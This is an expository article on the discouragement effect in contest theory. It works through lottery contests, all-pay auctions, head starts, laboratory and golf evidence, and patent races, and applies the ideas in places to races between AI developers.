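# The discouragement effect of large leads in contest theory

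## What a contest is and how a large lead can discourage

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals competing for something that only some of them will get. Examples include firms racing for a patent, employees seeking the same promotion, litigants, armies and tennis players. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) defines contests as games in which players spend costly resources they cannot get back, and in which each player's chance of success rises with its own spending relative to everyone else's. Losers therefore forfeit what they spent, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money.

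The discouragement effect is the tendency of contestants who are far behind to spend less, or to quit, because further spending would raise their chance of winning too little to be worthwhile. The contestant in front can then often spend less too. Economists usually call the two contestants the leader and the laggard, and they may differ in progress, ability or cost. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the idea to models of research races from 1983, 1985 and 1987, in which firms observe their rivals' progress and respond to it. The effect can arise from calculation alone, even if the laggard does not feel discouraged.

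### The payoff and the rules for winning

Those sums start from one formula. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, writes the payoff of contestant *i* as

$$\pi_i = p_i(e_1, \dots, e_n)\, v_i - e_i$$

or, in words, the chance of winning times the prize, minus effort. The letter *i* labels one of the *n* contestants. Effort, *e*, is whatever a contestant spends on winning (money, working hours, soldiers, computing power), in the same units as the prize so that one can subtract it. The prize, *v*, is what winning is worth, and it carries a label because the same prize may be worth more to one side than to another. The chance of winning, *p*, depends on everybody's effort, hence the list in brackets. And π is the expected payoff, the average result if the same contest took place many times over. Effort stands outside the multiplication because a contestant pays it win or lose.

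The results of a contest model depend on how it turns effort into chances of winning, and most of the literature uses one of two rules. In a Tullock lottery contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. In an all-pay auction, the side with the highest effort wins for certain, and no side gets its effort back.

The same spending can lead to very different payoffs under the two rules. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A spends 30, and B spends 10. In the lottery, A has a 75% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 45, while B has a 25% chance and an expected payoff of 15. In the all-pay auction, A is certain to win and nets 70, while B loses the 10 it spent.

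Both rules lie on a single scale of decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the usual way to vary decisiveness, which is to raise each effort to a power *r* before calculating the shares. When *r* is 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a coin toss. When *r* is 1, the contest is the lottery. At 2, A's chance in the example rises from 75% to 90%, and as *r* grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Under a very decisive rule, putting in slightly less effort than the rival is about as bad as putting in far less.

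### Equilibrium and continuation value

The efforts of 30 and 10 were arbitrary. To predict what rivals will spend, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of plans (one for each contestant) such that nobody can do better by changing only its own plan. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two AI firms, states this condition as "neither firm can gain from a deviation". Efforts of 30 and 10 don't meet it in the lottery, because when B spends 10, A can raise its payoff from 45 to about 47 by spending about 22 instead of 30. B would then have reason to reconsider too, and so on until neither wants to change.

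An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and both sides may wish they had spent less. A contest may also have more than one equilibrium. But the concept explains why discouragement can spread from the laggard to the leader. Each side chooses its effort based on the effort it expects from the other, so a leader who expects the laggard to hold back has a reason to hold back too.

Many contests also last for a while, so contestants have to judge what the rest of the contest is worth. A contestant's continuation value is what it expects to gain from now on, after future costs. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the equilibrium payoff a player expects from the competition still to come. A firm with a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and 20 still to spend, has a continuation value of 10, no matter how much it has already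 spent.

How hard the firm should fight for the next step depends on how much that step would change this figure. If a success would raise it from 10 to 25 and a failure would reduce it to zero, the step is worth 25 to the firm. Konrad explains discouragement the same way, arguing that players fight a stage only if they expect the improvement in continuation value to be worth the effort. That improvement can be very small for a laggard if winning the next stage would only draw it level, with a hard fight still ahead.

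### Three kinds of lead

"Being ahead" can mean at least three things, and they do not have the same effect on the rival.

One kind of lead comes from higher ability, which makes each unit of effort more productive, or from a lower cost of effort. A contestant who values the prize more has a similar advantage, and models often treat it as equivalent.

Another is a head start, an advantage that already counts towards the result before anyone spends effort. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a single rule that holds both:

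$$p_i = \frac{b_i + a_i x_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j \left(b_j + a_j x_j^{\,r}\right)}$$

Here *x* is effort, *r* is decisiveness as before, *a* is ability and *b* is the head start. The denominator adds up the same expression for every contestant. Ability multiplies effort, whereas a head start counts even when effort is zero.

This changes what happens later in the race. The following example, again with invented numbers, compares two leaders when *r* is 1. The able leader's effort counts double. The other leader has ordinary ability and a head start worth 10 units of effort. The laggard has neither advantage.

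| Situation | Chance of winning for the able leader | Chance of winning for the leader with a head start |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and laggard each spend 10 | 67% | 67% |
| Leader and laggard each spend 100 | 67% | 52% |
| Leader spends nothing, laggard spends 10 | 0% | 50% |

When both sides spend little, a leader with a head start looks the same as a leader with greater ability. Once both spend ten times as much, the head start has almost no effect, while the ability lead has not shrunk at all. But only the leader with the head start can safely ease off. Head starts partly replace effort, as Yu notes from earlier work, so an organiser who wants contestants to work hard will usually not give them.

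Some head starts do not fade like this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures the lead between AI labs in time. In its model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by the same factor, though the prize need not go to the lab that arrives first. In one version, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, which would raise an even chance to about 71%. Only the difference between the arrival dates counts, so a longer race does not dilute the lead.

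A lead can also consist of having fewer stages left to win. In a match won by the first player to take three sets, a player who is two sets up needs one more and the opponent needs three. Even if the two are equally good and neither has a head start in the next set, they have different amounts to gain from winning it. Deng and colleagues point out that an early win by chance is enough to make an even race lopsided in this way.

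Real leads usually combine several kinds of advantage. An AI developer with cheaper chips has a cost advantage, while one whose product customers already use has something closer to a head start. A developer that has solved most of the research problems for a new system has fewer stages left. Saying that a rival is "a year behind" could refer to any of these, and the rival would want to know which when deciding whether to carry on.

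### The laggard's effort and total effort

Much of the literature uses "discouragement effect" to mean a fall in total effort, the sum of all contestants' efforts. This is natural, since the typical model has an organiser who wants everyone to work as hard as possible. But total effort can rise even when the laggard's effort falls. Suppose two equal rivals each exert 25 units of effort. If a gap then opens, and the laggard drops to 15 while the leader goes up to 40, total effort rises from 50 to 55.

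In the textbook account, both sides reduce their effort. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* gives the intuition for a lottery contest. The stronger participant can get the same chance of winning with less effort, while each unit of the weaker one's effort now adds less to its chance.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, concluded that this account has no robust theoretical foundation for contests decided in a single round. Of the models in common use, they found only one, up to a change of notation, that matches the account exactly. In others, the two efforts move in opposite directions as the gap widens, and total effort may rise or fall. The effect on total effort can even depend on how one defines a wider gap. Making the strong side stronger and the weak side weaker by equal amounts may lower total effort in a model where changing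 them by equal proportions would not.

Experimental results are also mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues report one laboratory study in which unequal budgets reduced total effort but unequal valuations of the prize made no significant difference. In another, groups with unequal abilities spent more than any other groups, including evenly matched ones, and the increase came from the weaker players.

These results are strong evidence against the broad claim that inequality always lowers total effort in a contest. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a contestant who is far enough behind will cut back, because Drugov and Ryvkin mainly address total effort. However, they suspect that discouragement is also fragile in contests with several stages, and that it depends on how one models each stage. Total effort matters to someone who cares about the overall pace of the race, but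 the laggard's own effort is the better guide to whether a particular rival will drop out.

### What a laggard can do

A laggard has more options than fighting on or giving up. It can spend less, quit, spend more, gamble, or obstruct the leader.

A contestant who is behind can spend less and stay in the contest with a lower chance of winning, in case the leader falters, or quit and avoid all future costs. Quitting makes sense once the continuation value of staying in falls below what the contestant would get by leaving, which is zero in the basic model.

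More effort can be the right response to falling behind when losing is much worse than merely failing to win. Deng and colleagues cite work by the economist Alan Gelder in which a player in this position may fight far harder than the frontrunner if the loser faces a severe penalty. The cost of effort also matters. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where development has no direct cost, there is an equilibrium in which the firm behind always races at full speed while the firm ahead sometimes pauses.

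A gamble is a choice that makes results more variable, so the laggard may overtake the leader but may also fall further behind. Gambling appeals to the laggard if second place earns nothing, because finishing a distant second is then no worse than finishing a close second. In a technology race, the laggard may gamble by giving up safety work to gain speed or capability. Other people then bear part of the downside.

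Obstruction works on the other side of the ledger: the laggard uses sabotage, theft, lawsuits or lobbying to slow the leader down.

It is hard to tell when a laggard does better to spend less or quit than to gamble. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100, and that the laggard must spend another 12 to finish. If ordinary effort gives it a 5% chance of winning, carrying on has an expected payoff of −7, so it should quit. If a riskier approach at the same cost gives it a 15% chance, the expected payoff is +3, so it should gamble. But if the riskier approach also carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the laggard 50, the expected payoff falls to −2, and quitting is best again. Small changes in any of these figures can reverse the answer, and the calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to everybody else.

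People who write about AI disagree about whether a large lead makes rivals give up, and some expect that it will. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *the free world must prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, argues that once the United States is clearly going to win, China and other adversaries will know it and will have to negotiate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a coalition of democracies that would combine AI-based military superiority with an offer to share the benefits, until its adversaries' best option is to "give up competing with democracies" (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Neither proposal is a prediction about the effect of a lead alone, because both offer the laggard something for stopping, which raises the payoff from quitting above the zero of the basic model.

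Others expect falling behind to make a rival reckless, and one 2026 experiment is titled *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing over a risky technology, a laggard holds back if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate, and cuts corners if the two sides are highly adversarial and the gap is smaller. Aschenbrenner also regards a tight race as the most dangerous kind, but does not assume that a clear loser will accept defeat. His essay favors offering a deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western projects.

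## One-shot contests between unequal rivals

In a one-shot contest, both sides choose their effort once, at the same time, so neither can react to the other. Whether the laggard quits depends on the rule for winning and on whether the laggard is weaker than the leader or merely behind.

### The lottery contest with unequal prizes

Gordon Tullock introduced the lottery contest in his 1980 paper *Efficient rent seeking*. Rent seeking means spending resources to capture an existing benefit, such as an import licence, without producing anything new. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, quote Tullock's remark that the setting had "much resemblance to a court trial". Since Tullock's paper, economists have applied the model to lobbying, elections and research races.

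Suppose winning is worth *V* to the leader and a smaller amount, *v*, to the laggard. The low value can also stand for a high cost of effort. If the leader spends *X* and the laggard spends *y*, the laggard's expected payoff is

$$v\,\frac{y}{X+y} - y$$

The laggard should keep adding effort as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs. One more unit raises its chance of winning by X/(X+y)², and each unit costs 1. It should therefore stop where vX/(X+y)² = 1, which gives

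$$y = \sqrt{vX} - X$$

The laggard's best reply is its most profitable effort against a given level of spending by the leader, *X*. If the prize is worth *v* to the laggard, the best reply rises with *X* until *X* is a quarter of *v*, then falls, reaching zero when *X* equals *v*.

The leader does the same sum with *V* in place of *v*, so it stops where Vy/(X+y)² = 1. In equilibrium both conditions hold at once. It follows that vX = Vy, so the two efforts stand in the same proportion as the two values. Putting that back into either condition gives

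$$X = \frac{V^2 v}{(V+v)^2}, \qquad y = \frac{V v^2}{(V+v)^2}$$

If both sides value the prize at 100, each spends 25. If the laggard's value drops to 50, the leader spends 22.2 and the laggard 11.1. If it drops to 10, the leader spends 8.3 and the laggard 0.8. Both sides spend less as the gap in values widens, as in the textbook account of discouragement.

The laggard never quits, because it would do so only if the leader spent at least *v*, and the leader's spending, *X*, is always less than that. Driving the laggard out would cost the leader more than the small increase in its chance of winning is worth. Even when the leader values the prize ten times as much as the laggard does, the laggard keeps a 9% chance of winning.

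This result depends, though, on free entry and simultaneous moves. That laggard's expected payoff is less than 0.1, so an entry fee of 1 would keep it out. With values of 100 and 50, a leader who could commit to its spending first would do best to spend 50. The laggard's best reply would then be to spend nothing, and the leader would net 50 for certain, compared with an expected 44 when both move at once.

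### The all-pay auction with unequal prizes

Arye Hillman and John Riley analysed the all-pay auction as a model of political lobbying in 1989, and Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries analysed it more fully in 1996. No pair of fixed bids can be an equilibrium in this auction. Suppose the leader always bid 30. The laggard would either bid 31 and win, or bid nothing if the prize were worth less than 31 to it. But if the laggard bid nothing, the leader should have bid close to zero. The laggard could then win with a small bid, which would give the leader a reason to bid more again.

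Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable, like a penalty taker. In equilibrium, each side picks its bid at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent among all the bids it might make. One can find these probabilities in three steps.

1. The laggard never bids more than *v*. The leader can therefore bid *v* (or a hair more), win for certain and keep V − v.
2. Every other bid the leader might make must pay the same. If G(b) is the chance that the laggard bids less than *b*, then V·G(b) − b = V − v, so G(b) = 1 − v/V + b/V. As *b* shrinks to zero, this becomes 1 − v/V, which is the chance that the laggard bids nothing.
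3. Since bidding nothing is one of the laggard's options and pays zero, all its other bids must pay zero on average as well. If F(b) is the chance that the leader bids less than *b*, then v·F(b) − b = 0, so F(b) = b/v. The leader's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *v*.

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) gives the same solution. When the leader's value is 100, the laggard stays out half the time if its own value is 50 and 90% of the time if its value is 10. When it enters, it bids as much as the leader, with an average of v/2. Data from only the contests that the laggard entered would therefore show no discouragement.

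The table compares the two rules when the prize is worth 100 to the leader.

| Laggard's value | Lottery: leader's effort | Lottery: laggard's effort | Auction: leader's average bid | Auction: laggard's average bid | Auction: chance the laggard stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 90% |

The leader's average bid in the auction is half of *v*, the laggard's value for the prize, however much the leader values it. If the leader's value doubles, the only change is that the laggard bids zero more often.

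The auction produces more total effort when the rivals are close, and the lottery produces more when they are far apart. The auction's decisive rule makes near-equals fight hard but gives a weak contestant little reason to take part. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, credit Hanming Fang with finding that the order switches when *V* is 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times *v*.

### A head start in place of weakness

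Now suppose the two sides are equally able and both value the prize at 100, but the leader starts with *h* units of effort already counted. The results below follow from the same reasoning, and the numbers are illustrative.

In the lottery, the laggard's best reply depends on the leader's total, *X*, which is now the head start plus any new effort. That reply is 10√X − X, the earlier formula with *v* set to 100. The leader's most profitable total follows the same formula, with the laggard's effort in place of *X*. Without a head start, both totals are 25.

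When the prize is 100, a leader with a head start of 10 still aims for a total of 25, including the head start, so it spends 15. The laggard faces the same total as before, so it still spends 25 and wins half the time. A head start of up to 25 only saves the leader money. Drugov and Ryvkin give the general result, in which each contestant spends a quarter of the prize minus its own head start.

Once *h* passes 25, the leader has nothing left to cut. It spends nothing, its total is just *h*, and the laggard's best reply becomes

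$$y = 10\sqrt{h} - h$$

When the leader has a head start of 50, the laggard spends 20.7 and has a 29% chance of winning. At 75 it spends 11.6. At 100 it spends nothing, because the first unit of effort against a head start of *h* raises its chance of winning by about 1/*h*, which is worth no more than the unit costs once *h* reaches 100.

So the leader cuts back first, and the laggard only later. In a lottery, a large enough head start makes even a laggard as good as the leader quit, whereas with unequal prizes a laggard never quits, however weak it is. This is because exerting enough effort to drive the laggard out is never worthwhile for the leader, while a head start requires no effort at this stage and can be any size.

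In the all-pay auction, the laggard has to bid more than *h* to have any chance and will never bid more than 100. By adding 100 − h, the leader can bring its total to 100 and win for certain, which leaves it with *h*. Each new bid *x* that the leader might make must pay the same, so

$$100\,G(h+x) - x = h, \qquad G(h+x) = \frac{h+x}{100}$$

where *G* is again the chance that the laggard bids less than the amount in brackets. At x = 0 this chance is h/100. Since the laggard would never make a bid between zero and *h*, which is bound to lose, h/100 must be the chance that it bids nothing. It therefore stays out half the time at a head start of 50, and always at 100. The matching calculation for the leader shows that it adds no new effort with the same probability, h/100.

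| Head start | Lottery: leader's new effort | Lottery: laggard's effort | Auction: leader's average new bid | Auction: laggard's average bid | Auction: chance the laggard stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 28.1 | 46.9 | 25% |
| 50 | 0 | 20.7 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a head start of 50 in the auction, the laggard spends three times as much as the leader on average, even though it stays out half the time. When it enters, it bids between 50 and 100, because a smaller bid could not overcome the head start. In the lottery, however, it makes a moderate effort every time.

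Under both rules, the laggard gives up permanently once catching up would cost as much as the prize is worth.

### The case against a general discouragement effect

Drugov and Ryvkin base their objection to a general discouragement effect on how a contestant's strength, which they call its type, enters a model. (Their paper came out in the *Review of Economic Design* in 2025.)

A model has relative types if only the comparison between the two contestants matters. Ability in a lottery contest works this way, since doubling both sides' ability doesn't change their shares, and therefore doesn't change their efforts. A model has absolute types if making two equal rivals stronger together changes how hard they work. Prize values work this way, since if both sides value the prize at 200 instead of 100, each spends 50 instead of 25.

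With absolute types, the effect of inequality alone is hard to isolate, because widening the gap usually changes the general level of effort too. In the lottery with unequal prizes, total effort is Vv/(V+v), where V is the leader's value and v is the laggard's. If both values start at 100 and the laggard's falls to 50, total effort falls from 50 to 33. If the leader's value instead rises to 300 and the laggard's falls to 75, the gap is even wider, but total effort rises to 60.

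Drugov and Ryvkin show that total effort in any model with absolute types depends on some average of the two types. In this lottery it is the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the smaller type. Widening the gap while keeping the harmonic mean fixed therefore leaves total effort unchanged. For the usual kinds of average, there is always a way to widen the gap that raises total effort and another that lowers it.

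As long as both sides are still spending, total effort in the lottery contest depends only on the sum of the two head starts, not on how unequal they are. Giving the leader a head start of 20 units lowers total effort from 50 to 30, and so does giving each side 10.

With relative types this problem doesn't arise, and a wider gap can still raise total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin's counterexample is a contest for a prize of 1, in which effort *e* costs e²/2 and the leader's chance of winning is

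$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t_1}{t_2}\,e_1 - \frac{t_2}{t_1}\,e_2$$

Let *t* denote a contestant's type, with the leader (contestant 1) having the higher type. A higher type makes a contestant's own effort more effective and its rival's less effective. Each unit of the leader's effort adds t₁/t₂ to its chance of winning, whatever the laggard does, and each extra unit becomes more burdensome as a contestant works harder. The leader therefore chooses an effort of t₁/t₂ and the laggard chooses t₂/t₁. The sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is smallest when the number is 1, so total effort is lowest when the two types are equal and rises as they diverge.

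With these exact constants, equal rivals only break even, and once a gap opens the laggard would do better to spend nothing. The point still holds if luck plays a larger part. Suppose each unit of effort moves the odds by half as much, which halves both efforts. Equal rivals then spend 0.5 each. If t₁/t₂ is 1.2, the leader spends 0.6 and the laggard about 0.42, for a total just under 1.02. Total effort has risen by less than 2%, and the laggard has cut its own effort by a sixth.

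Drugov and Ryvkin do not rule out that a model with discouragement may be the one that fits reality, or that people become discouraged for psychological reasons that these models do not include.

Sorokin and Matros question a different assumption. In a lottery contest, a side that is already spending more than its rival makes the rival's next unit of effort less effective by spending more still. If the laggard spends 10 and the leader 20, one more unit from the laggard raises its chance by about 2.2 percentage points. If the leader spends 40, the same unit adds only 1.6. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression, and they prove that every contest in the Tullock family has it, at any level of decisiveness. Their own rule allows the opposite as well:

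$$P = \frac{1}{2} + (x-y)\left(c - b(x+y) + a\,xy\right)$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two efforts, *P* is the chance that the first side wins, *c* is the return on the first bit of effort, and *b* is how fast returns diminish. When *a* is positive, the leading side suppresses the trailing side. When *a* is negative, extra effort by the leading side makes the trailing side's effort more effective, which the paper calls empowerment.

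Patent races could involve either suppression or empowerment. If patents are strong and little knowledge leaks out, more research by the leading firm closes off the most promising line of work. If rivals can copy, license or reverse-engineer its discoveries, or hire its staff, the same research helps the firm behind make progress. A contestant who finds itself behind invests more under empowerment and less under moderate suppression.

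Empowerment does not make a contest more intense overall. If *b* and *c* equal 1 and each unit of effort costs one half, two equal rivals each spend about 0.21 when *a* is −2, 0.25 when *a* is 0 and 0.5 when *a* is 2. With still stronger suppression, their average effort falls again. A lead is worth more if it holds the rival back, so up to a point both sides compete harder for it.

The contestants in this model are also identical, and "leading" means only spending more than the other. The model is relevant to how a laggard might react to a leader's spending, but it does not solve the case in which one side is weaker from the start.

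### Laboratory evidence

*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, by Christoph March and Marco Sahm, reports an experiment in which 192 participants played repeated lottery contests at the Technical University of Munich in 2015. In each round, each participant had 600 points, worth one cent each, and could spend them on lottery tickets against a randomly chosen opponent. The prize was 200 points for the first 20 rounds and 1,000 for the last ten. Each point bought one ticket in the equal version, while in the unequal version one member of each pair got two tickets per point.

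Because the advantage here is in ability, theory predicts that unequal rivals will spend the same amount as each other, 11% less than equal rivals would. Average spending in the later rounds, calculated for each prize and role, differed from this prediction.

| | Prize of 200 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: equal rivals | 50 | 250 |
| Theory: either side of an unequal pair | 44 | 222 |
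| Observed: equal rivals | 60.3 | 260.3 |
| Observed: weaker side | 54.0 | 191.2 |
| Observed: stronger side | 58.7 | 259.0 |

In March and Sahm's experiment, weaker players spent 10% less than evenly matched players when the prize was small and 27% less when it was large. Stronger players hardly cut back. The weaker players' reduction at the large prize was statistically significant with or without controls for participants' characteristics, but the reduction at the small prize was significant only with them.

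March and Sahm suggest that the cause is disappointment aversion, a dislike of getting less than one expected. A favorite expects to win, so losing would hurt more, and it keeps spending to avoid that. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the weaker side's effort rose during the experiment. At the large prize, its average effort went from 155 in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three, when it was only about 10% below that of equal rivals. Participants swapped roles halfway through, and March and Sahm had assigned the more cautious half to the weak role first. More cautious people spent less at this prize, so the swap, rather than people learning to play as theory predicts, may account for much of the rise.

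Other experiments that March and Sahm cite suggest that the size of the gap matters. In one, strong players kept their spending steady when their advantage was two to one, but both sides spent less when it was four to one. In another, both sides spent less at a ratio of about 2.3, although the prize was only 20 pence.

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues ran an all-pay auction with 240 participants at the University of Bonn. The prize was worth 180 to the stronger side and 60 to the weaker. In theory, the weaker side should have bid zero two-thirds of the time and averaged 10, while the stronger side averaged 30. The weaker side did bid less, but both sides often bid zero, which the theory predicts only for the weaker side.

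Another version of the experiment capped bids at 29. A cap that low stops the stronger side from outbidding the weaker one, and in theory both should then bid the maximum. As predicted, the cap brought the weaker side back into the contest. A different version let the weaker side win ties. The weaker side then bid more, but the stronger side became less aggressive, and total bids rose by less than expected.

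### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011). Brown compared the same professional golfers' scores (lower is better) on the same courses with and without Tiger Woods in the tournament. *The Superstar Effect* (2012), a blog post that quotes the article at length, gives the main figures for 1999 to 2006. When Woods played, top-ranked players took 0.6 more strokes in the first round, and ranked players took 0.7 to 1.3 more over the whole tournament, depending on their rank. On average, fewer than two strokes separate first place from second.

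Several details fit the idea that players try less hard when they are unlikely to win. The effect disappeared when Woods was playing badly. Unranked golfers, who had little hope of winning anyway, did not score significantly worse in the first round. Brown also found no sign that players were taking more risks, which could also have raised their scores. Players lost little money by easing off. Brown estimated that a typical ranked golfer who played one stroke better in every tournament with Woods would have earned only about $28,000 more over eight years. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a press release, reports Brown's estimate that Woods gained nearly $6 million from the other players' reduced effort.

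Brown inferred effort from scores instead of measuring it directly, and nerves would produce the same scores. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), Brown found no statistically significant evidence of intimidation, but a few tour players thought the problem was "trying too hard".

A more serious statistical problem is that everyone in a tournament plays in the same wind and on the same greens, so a hundred bad scores from one weekend may have a single cause. Woods's presence varies only by tournament, so the evidence consists of fewer than 300 tournaments rather than many thousands of independent rounds. In 2014 Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman objected that Brown's results do not hold when the analysis accounts for this and includes some tournaments that Brown had left out.

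Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, then repeated the analysis. Using a sample close to Brown's, they estimated that top players took 0.87 more strokes in the first round when Woods was there, a larger effect than Brown had found. This estimate remained significant at the 5% level when they allowed for shared conditions within a tournament. When they included the extra tournaments, it fell to 0.68 and was significant only at the 10% level. Over whole tournaments, they estimated an effect of 1.1 or 1.2 strokes, with a margin of error of about two strokes either way.

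Babington and colleagues conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect. That seems fair for whole tournaments, but their estimates are close to Brown's and differ mostly in being less certain. The first-round result for top players is weaker but still present.

The evidence for a general effect is much weaker. Babington and colleagues tested for one using Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. These athletes dominated their sports about as much as Woods did, or more. When Sörenstam played, top women golfers scored 0.1 strokes worse in the first round and 0.6 strokes better over the tournament, but neither difference was statistically significant. The skiing data also showed no reliable effect on highly ranked competitors.

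Results from other sports are mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list one study that found a negative effect in chess, and others that found positive effects in sprinting, other track and field events, and swimming. The positive results mostly come from races in which rivals compete side by side, where a fast neighbor may help a swimmer or runner keep up the pace. It may also matter how much athletes save by trying less. A golfer can save hours of practice by not preparing fully for a tournament, but a sprinter already at the starting line saves very little by running slowly.

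Golf is also a poor match for a contest between two rivals with one prize. Babington and colleagues cite theoretical work in which facing a stronger rival always reduces a contestant's effort when there are only two contestants, but does so in larger contests only if the rival is far enough ahead. Golf also pays well for lower places. The winner of a men's tour event takes 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%, so a golfer who has no chance of beating Woods still has good reason to try to beat everybody else.

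## Patent races: when the firm behind stops spending

A patent race resembles a contest between two rivals for one prize more closely than a golf tournament does. Firms pay for research until one of them makes a discovery and gets a legal monopoly on it. The race can last for years, so each firm has time to watch the other's progress and adjust its spending.

### Races without memory

The first influential game-theoretic models of research races came from Glenn Loury in 1979 and from Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. In these models, a firm chooses how much research to do, which gives it a fixed monthly chance of making the discovery until somebody succeeds. Past work does not affect that chance.

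Economists call a patent race memoryless when a firm's past efforts don't affect its current chance of success. The first firm to succeed wins, but a firm that has tried for years without success is no closer to winning than one that has just started. If it had a 2% chance of success each month at the outset, it still has a 2% chance after five years of failure, and so does a new rival with the same budget.

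No firm can be discouraged in a memoryless race because no firm can fall behind. Later work by Jennifer Reinganum let firms adjust their research as the race went on, but they had no reason to react to each other's past efforts, which still didn't affect anyone's chance of winning from then on. The firms compete hard until one of them makes the discovery. These models were useful for studying whether competition leads to too much research, but they cannot explain how a firm behaves when it is behind.

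Dasgupta and Stiglitz also studied a version without luck, in which research leads to the discovery on a predictable date. The result is the opposite in that version, and the slightest advantage keeps every rival out.

### Why a small lead can end the race at once

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a tiny lead can make the firm behind stop spending, even when luck plays a part. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the total time it has spent on research, so early research is an investment. If the patent is worth 100 and a year's work costs 10, a beginner with a 5% chance of success loses 5 that year on average, while an experienced firm with a 20% chance gains 10.

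The patent would cover the cost of one research programme but not two, so both firms would expect a loss if both carried on to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier, say by a week, and each can see what the other is doing.

If both firms carry on, they gain experience at the same speed, so the leader stays a week ahead. Eventually the leader has enough experience to expect a profit from then on even if its rival never leaves, and will certainly stay. The laggard, with a week's less experience, would still expect a loss from staying, so it has to leave. It does best to quit immediately, because it can foresee this from the beginning and the years before that point cost more than they bring in.

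The laggard quits even though its chance of winning might be almost as good as the leader's. A 49% chance of the patent doesn't justify staying in if the patent doesn't cover the cost of two programmes and the leader is sure to outlast the laggard. If the patent were valuable enough to pay for both programmes, each firm would stay in whatever the other did, and a small lead would not drive either out.

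The argument also depends on the laggard being unable to overtake the leader in experience. The laggard can get lucky and make the discovery first, but it can never become the favorite while the leader keeps working. Fudenberg and colleagues restored the race in two ways, by letting a firm jump ahead and by hiding its current work from its rival.

### A lucky jump

One model of a patent race splits the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the patentable design, so a less experienced firm may complete the first stage before its rival does.

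Suppose that each firm in the second stage has a yearly chance of success θ, that a year's research there costs *c*, and that the interest rate is *r*. If the patent is worth *V*, the second stage is worth

$$\frac{\theta V - c}{r + \theta} \ \text{ to a firm alone in it}, \qquad \frac{\theta V - c}{r + 2\theta} \ \text{ to each of two firms.}$$

With a patent worth 100, a 20% yearly chance of success, a yearly cost of 10 and interest of 5%, being in the final stage is worth 40 to a firm that is alone there and about 22 to a firm that has a rival there. Suppose first-stage research costs 5 a year and also has a 20% yearly chance of success (these numbers are also invented). While both firms are in the first stage, a year's work brings each about 8 in expected value, so both continue. Once one firm reaches the final stage, the other would gain only about 22 by joining it. A year's work is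 then worth about 4.4, less than it costs, so the firm behind quits.

The later starter keeps going because the firm that started first could easily be the one to quit. With different costs and chances of success, the later starter may still quit at the outset or set itself a deadline.

### A race worked backwards from the finish

In the other version, research progress does not depend on luck. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or rush and take two. It knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. The first firm to cover the distance gets the patent. If both get there in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

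Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and rushing costs 20. Rushing is wasteful, so a firm with no rival would never do it. One can solve the race by working backward from the end.

If both firms have one step left, both rush, because a firm that took a single step would lose to one that took two. Each pays 20 for an even chance of winning 100, so the position is worth 30 to each.

When the leader has one step left and the laggard has two, both firms must randomize, as in the all-pay auction. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the laggard could rush and force a tie, for a payoff of 50 − 20 = 30. If the leader were sure to rush, the laggard would quit, and a single step would have won at lower cost. The leader takes a single step 40% of the time, since a 40% chance of a tie worth 50 exactly covers the laggard's cost of 20. The laggard quits 70% of the time, so the leader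 expects 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80 from a single step, the same as it would get for certain by rushing.

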